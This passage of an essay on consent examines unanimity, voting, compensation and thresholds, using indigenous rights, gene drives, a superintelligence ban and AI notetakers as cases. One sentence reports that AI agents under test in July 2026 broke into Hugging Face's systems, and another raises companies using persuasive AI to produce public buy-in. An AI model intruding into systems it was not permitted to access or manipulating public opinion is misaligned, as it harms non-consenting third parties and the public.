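The declaration treats some acts more strictly than others. Article 10 forbids relocating indigenous peoples without their consent. For projects such as mines, Article 32 requires states to consult them "in order to obtain" their consent, but doesn't specify what happens if they refuse.

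Supporters of a veto argue that consent means little if people can't refuse. A surgeon who asks for a patient's consent and operates after she refuses has only consulted her. Governments reply that they have to consider everyone, including people in a distant city who need power from a dam. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's expert on indigenous rights, denied that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives a general veto. But he thought that a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without their consent. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory.

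The UN's 2018 decision on gene drives leaves the same question open. Moloo describes it as requiring organisations to obtain free, prior and informed consent from communities that a release might affect. But under the text in InforMEA's *Synthetic biology*, the requirement applies only "where appropriate", "approval and involvement" can take the place of consent, and consent need only be "sought or obtained". A government could argue that it had complied by asking, even if the community refused. The decision also covers only organisms with gene drives, so it didn't apply to either release in Burkina Faso.

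### Why everyone never agrees

A stricter rule would require every affected person's consent. If each of n people independently agrees with probability p, the chance that all of them agree is pⁿ:

| People asked | Each agrees with probability 0.999 | Each agrees with probability 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 759, as in Bana | 47% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

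Even if only one person in a thousand would refuse, a town of 10,000 will almost never agree unanimously. In Bana's survey, five of the 148 people didn't agree.

Neighbours talk to each other, so their decisions aren't really independent, and unanimity is more likely than the table suggests. But if one refusal can stop everything, the neighbours also have a strong reason to pressure whoever refuses, and consent they get that way may not be freely given. The last person to agree can also demand a lot in return. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that the more people have to agree, the less anyone suffers from other people's decisions, but the harder it becomes to decide anything.

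Suppose a release would benefit 900 villagers by 10 units each and harm the other 100 by 50 units each, perhaps because those 100 make their living catching a fish that eats mosquito larvae. The gains total 9,000 and the losses 5,000.

| Rule | What happens | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | No release, unless the 900 pay the 100 enough | The 900 go without the benefit |
| Majority vote | The release wins by 900 to 100 | The 100 |
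| Representatives decide | It depends on whom they listen to | Anyone they overlook |
| The 900 compensate the 100 | Each of the 900 pays 5.56 and still gains 4.44 | Anyone whose real loss is more than 50 |
| Only people who would lose more than 60 must agree | The release goes ahead without asking anyone | The 100 |

The result of a majority vote also depends on who may vote. In 2016, residents of the Florida Keys voted on a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. The county as a whole supported the trial, but voters in Key Haven, where it was planned, opposed it. Kolopack and colleagues report that the conflicting votes stalled the decision.

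Representatives can learn more about a release than most voters have time to, which is a good reason to use them. They are less useful to people who live outside the area they represent, such as the villagers downwind of Bana. Compensation works well when people lose fish but badly when they lose an origin story, and someone other than the victim usually sets the amount.

The threshold of impact is the most practical rule for small effects, because it avoids a vote on matters as minor as a neighbour's barbecue. In the example, lowering it from 60 to 40 would give all 100 fishers a veto, so whoever sets the number largely decides the outcome. The rule can also miss small harms that add up. If an act causes a loss of 1 to each of 10,000 people, every individual loss is below the threshold, though the total is 10,000.

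A person who refused still has a claim under any of these substitutes. If a release goes ahead against the wishes of the 100, its defenders need a justification other than consent, such as a fair vote or a duty to prevent deaths. The consent rule would be safest if it gave a veto to people facing serious, irreparable harm and used one of the other procedures for everyone else.

### An act that affects the whole future

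Demski suggested that his robot might ask only the people an action affects. This is little help with an action that affects the whole future, which, as he noted, would seem to require everyone's consent. If each of eight billion people agreed with probability 0.999, about eight million would still refuse, and nobody can ask people who haven't been born.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, proposes a substitute for unanimity. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

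Public buy-in is a much weaker requirement than everyone's consent, which makes it achievable. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed or who measures it. The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The poll is strong evidence of what Americans thought, but they can't consent for people in Burkina Faso.

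A ban also harms some people, such as someone with a fatal disease who might want to take the risk for the chance of a cure. Under the consent rule, her claim is weaker than that of someone who refuses the risk, because building a machine that endangers everybody crosses that person's boundary, while not building it doesn't cross hers. But a government that enforces the ban restricts developers without their consent, and has to justify this by the danger to others.

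The order of the two conditions matters too, because the public's agreement would be uninformed if it came before scientists understood the risks. Companies hoping to end the ban could also use persuasive AI to produce the buy-in they need. As with a gene drive, the public might be unable to reverse its decision once the system existed.

### People who never chose the agent

Less powerful agents also affect people who never agreed to deal with them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not consented to any involvement. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders, and suggest that agents acting for several people will need ways to negotiate group consent.

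An AI notetaker, for example, joins a video call, records what people say and writes a summary. The host has agreed to this, but she can't agree for her guests, just as an Amazon customer can't waive Amazon's claims. American federal law generally lets one participant consent to a recording, while California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued the notetaking company Otter.ai. He alleged that its software had recorded him on a call without his consent, although he had no Otter account, and that the company used such recordings to train its AI.

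Getting everyone's consent is realistic for a small call. If each of five guests agrees with probability 0.95, all five agree 77 per cent of the time, and when someone refuses, the host can take her own notes. With 50 guests, the chance that everyone agrees falls to 8 per cent. The software could then leave out what the people who refuse say, though other people's replies may still reveal it.

A guest may also find it hard to refuse. Someone at a job interview might worry that she won't get the job if she objects to the notetaker. The software could prompt each guest for permission privately before the call and, if anyone refused, show the host only a message that recording was unavailable. This would work less well in an interview with one candidate, because the host would know who had refused.

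Asking everyone on the call for consent still leaves out the absent people they discuss. If two managers discuss a colleague's illness, neither can waive her claim to privacy. They might have discussed it without the notetaker, but the notetaker turns a passing remark into a searchable record that others may read. The notetaker could leave health information about absent people out of its summary by default and delete the recording after the managers have checked the notes.
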